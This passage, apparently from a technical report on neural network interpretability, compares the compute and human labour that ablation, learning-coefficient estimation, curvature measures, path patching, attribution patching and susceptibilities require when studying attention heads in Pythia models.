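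The ratio depends heavily on what the ablation is for. A thousand texts may be plenty for an average, but finding the rare contexts where a head matters most takes many more. Wang and colleagues searched 100,000 texts for each head. That comes to about 1.8 million text passes for the whole model, nearly three quarters of the compute needed for its wrLLCs.

Taking fewer samples also reduces the computation. In their large SGLD sweep, Ji and colleagues ran two chains of 160 updates per head with batches of eight short strings, which took 7,680 text passes per head instead of 153,600. The sweep still took about 16 million updates because it covered so many components, checkpoints and task variants. The chains ended far from the trained model, so they didn't give a usable estimate of the coefficient.

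Both methods can save computation by storing intermediate results. Ablating a head in layer 10 doesn't change the outputs of layers 0 to 9, so they can be reused. In Pythia-1B, this nearly halves the computation needed to ablate all the heads. Ji and colleagues also reused stored results when measuring random weight shifts, and a pair of shifts in the last layer took about an eleventh as much computation as a pair in the first.

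### Curvature measurements

The alternatives to SGLD vary widely in how much compute they need. The table uses the settings that Ji and colleagues chose for Pythia-1B and assumes that multiplying a vector by the Hessian takes as much compute as two gradient steps.

| Measurement of one head | Work | Equivalent forward runs over the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 1 run | 1 |
| Gain Fisher | 4 runs with the output slightly rescaled | 4 |
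| Fisher trace | 64 Hessian products | 384 |
| Lanczos spectrum | 4 starting vectors × 32 products | 768 |
| Metropolis estimate | 4 chains × 768 proposals | 3,072 |

For Pythia-1B, the Lanczos spectrum is a better choice than the Metropolis estimate because it takes a quarter of the compute and covers every temperature instead of one. It leaves out the non-quadratic part of the loss, but that part is tiny close to the trained weights.

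Wang and colleagues say the Hessian trace takes a similar amount of compute to the learning coefficient. At their settings of 100 texts and 50 random directions, the trace takes about 30,000 text passes per head, a fifth of the wrLLC figure above. The Hessian rank takes more compute than the trace because their method approximates a step function with a polynomial of degree 100, which requires about 100 Hessian products for each random vector.

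### Routes and groups of heads

Single-head costs grow in proportion to the number of heads. Path patching and joint ablation grow faster.

| Number of possible tests | 16 heads in 2 layers | 128 heads in 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 16 | 128 |
| Sender–receiver pairs | 64 | 7,680 |
| Routes into queries, keys or values | 192 | 23,040 |
| Joint ablations of two heads | 120 | 8,128 |
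| Joint ablations of three heads | 560 | 341,376 |
| Joint ablations of any subset | 65,536 | about $3.4\times10^{38}$ |

The number of sender–receiver pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. One run per sender can record the altered inputs of all the later heads at once, so only the final run of path patching has to be repeated for every route. Testing all the routes in Pythia-1B would take about 23,200 runs. By comparison, ablation takes 130 runs, and estimating the wrLLCs of the same heads takes as much computation as 307,200 runs on batches of equal size. Testing only the routes into one late head's queries takes at most about 240 runs.

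The number of subsets limits joint ablation because it doubles with each added head. Testing all 65,536 subsets of the two-layer model's heads is feasible, but takes about 27 times as much compute as estimating its wrLLCs. Testing every subset is infeasible for Pythia-1B, so researchers use a greedy search, which adds the most useful component at each step. Choosing 26 of 144 components this way takes 3,419 evaluations.

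Learning coefficients have the same problem, because each group of components needs its own sampling run. Even using small output changes instead of sampling, Ji and colleagues tested only 86 of the 10,296 possible pairs of components. Testing those pairs at 154 checkpoints on four sets of strings took 52,976 measurements.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing each head's output without making the replacements one by one. Neel Nanda proposed it in 2023 as a faster substitute for patching activations. It treats the chosen measure $m$, such as a logit difference, as a straight-line function of the head's output:

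$$m(M(x;a))-m(M(x))\approx\sum_i (a_i-o_i)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial o_i}.$$

One forward run on the corrupted text gives the substitutes $a_i$. One forward and one backward run on the clean text give the outputs $o_i$ and the gradients for every head at once. Together, these take about as much compute as four forward runs, whether the model has 16 heads or 128. Routes can be scored from the same runs by multiplying the change a sender makes in a receiver's input by the gradient at that input.

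Attribution patching's approximation fails when the metric $m$ responds nonlinearly to removing a head. In the earlier example, one head alone sets the log-odds between two tokens to 6. Removing it raises the loss on the preferred token by 0.69, but the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.015, because small changes in the log-odds barely affect the loss when the model is nearly certain. If $m$ is the logit difference, the prediction is exact in this example because $m$ changes linearly with the head's output. This is a good reason to score attribution patching with logits instead of loss.

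Attention weights can saturate in the same way. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the first position's softmax input is 8 higher than the second's. If the corrupted text reverses this difference, the attention weight on the first position falls from 0.9997 to 0.0003. The gradient predicts a fall of about 0.005, so an earlier head that controls this choice would seem unimportant.

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified saturation and cancellation as the two main causes of missed components. In cancellation, a component's direct effect nearly offsets its effect through later layers, so a small error in either can hide the component. They reduced the errors from saturation by recomputing the softmax with the substituted queries and keys, and those from cancellation by repeating the backward run, each time removing the gradients through one layer. The extra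 runs make the method slower, but it can still take much less compute than patching every component.

KL divergence from the original predictions can't be used with the formula because it has its minimum at the unmodified model, so every gradient is zero and every head scores zero. The gain Fisher avoids this by measuring curvature, but it needs separate runs for each head. Ji and colleagues found that, over training, its partial correlation with the effect of shrinking the output by 5% was 1.00, both in levels and in changes. This held even for the circuit components, although the gain Fisher tracked the effect of removing them completely less well. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore comes from using a local measurement to estimate the effect of a larger change.

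A researcher could use attribution patching to pick 20 heads and then ablate only those 20, which takes about 25 runs in total instead of 130. This is a sensible way to find important heads quickly, but a head's exclusion from the 20 is weak evidence that it is unimportant.

### The price of susceptibilities

Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of susceptibilities at one checkpoint grows as

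$$mC(T+kF),$$

where $m$ is the number of components, $C$ the number of sampled weight settings per component, $T$ the cost of a training step, $k$ the number of datasets to compare and $F$ the cost of a forward pass. They put $C$ at roughly 100, although they used 800 draws per component for datasets in the two-layer model and 400 for single tokens.

With 13 datasets and $T=3F$, each draw takes $16F$ of compute, more than four fifths of it to evaluate the datasets. Computing a separate learning coefficient on each dataset would take $13T=39F$ per draw. That is about 2.4 times as much compute as susceptibilities need, and on this count the ratio can never exceed three. Susceptibilities have a larger advantage with single tokens, because one forward pass gives the losses on all the tokens in a text.

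Baker and colleagues report that measuring all 384 heads at a single checkpoint cost about \$2,000 for Pythia-410M and \$5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, or roughly \$5 and \$13 a head. They say preliminary work suggests that measuring far fewer heads could preserve most of the signal.

The compute needed for both susceptibilities and circuit discovery by ablation grows in proportion to the number of components and the amount of text. Susceptibilities also require sampling, which accounts for most of the difference in compute. Ablating the same components on the same datasets takes about $mkF$, so susceptibilities take 123 times as much compute with $C=100$ and 985 times as much with $C=800$.

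Actual running times can differ a lot from such counts. The single-token measurements on the three-million-parameter model took 800 GPU-hours (50 hours on 16 A100s, a type of data-centre GPU). They apparently covered the final checkpoint of each of four training runs, or about 200 GPU-hours per checkpoint. The dataset measurements took about 200 GPU-hours for 29 checkpoints, or about seven per checkpoint. Yet the single-token measurements evaluated only about 25% more text per component and dataset at each checkpoint. Much of the gap probably comes from saving and processing a separate loss for every token, which the formula leaves out.

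### The work that people do

Researchers also spend time choosing sampler settings. Trying every combination of five step sizes, four temperatures and four localization strengths on one head takes 64,000 gradient steps, at 800 per combination. That is more than half the steps needed to measure all 128 heads of Pythia-1B once. Researchers then have to judge which results are sound. Baker and colleagues call the effect of these settings on susceptibilities "poorly understood". Ji and colleagues tuned their SGLD sweep on heads at step 2,000, then adjusted the settings by hand for larger components.

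The settings can also affect conclusions about when a change happened. For several datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the whole-model coefficient fell between about steps 5,500 and 8,000, rather than between steps 6,500 and 8,500 as in earlier work. They think the most likely reason is that they had raised the inverse temperature from 23 to 30.

Ablation needs less tuning than learned-complexity measures, but path patching and counterfactual ablation need well-matched pairs of original and corrupted texts. A template can generate thousands of pairs for the Mary-and-John task, though it's much less clear what the corrupted text should be for a head that completes phrases from news reports.

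Labelling takes the most human time. Wang and colleagues sorted their heads' contexts using rules that relied partly on a list of phrases, which they compiled by reading the contexts. At five seconds per context, reading 1,000 contexts for each of 16 heads would take 22 hours. Doing the same for every head in Pythia-1B would take 178 hours, or more than four working weeks. Computing a learning coefficient or an ablation score doesn't remove this work, because somebody still has to find out what a high-scoring head does.

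### Measuring many checkpoints

Measuring all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B would take about 115 GPU-hours for the ablations above and about 17,000 for the wrLLCs. Both can run without supervision once the settings are fixed, so repeating them takes more computing time but need not add human work. Ji and colleagues give this as an advantage of geometric measurements over circuits, which researchers assemble by hand for one task and one checkpoint at a time. Geometric measurements do have that advantage over circuits, but so do ablation scores, which Ji and colleagues also computed automatically for every component at every checkpoint.

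Baker and colleagues limit the compute needed by spacing checkpoints roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that doubling the length of training adds only a few. They say the total is typically comparable to the compute used for training. The two-layer model fits this only loosely. Its training took about 50,000 steps with batches of 100 texts, or 15 million text passes. With $C=100$, susceptibilities for the 16 heads and the full model at 29 checkpoints would take about three times as much compute as training. With the 800 draws actually used, they would take about 27 times as much. The wrLLCs alone would take nearly five times as much. In larger models, measuring one checkpoint takes less compute relative to training. Pythia-1B trained on about 300 billion tokens, and a set of wrLLCs at the settings above uses 6.7 billion.

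Ablation is more practical for a single finished model because it takes less compute than estimating the wrLLC, and it ranked the heads of the two-layer model in almost the same order. The standard test for induction heads, which uses repeated random tokens, takes even less compute because one run gives the attention patterns of all the heads.

There is a stronger case for using the wrLLC to study how heads develop, but this requires sampling at every checkpoint in the series. If a researcher only wants to find when a head's importance changes, it makes more sense to run ablations at every checkpoint and estimate the wrLLC only at the few around a change.
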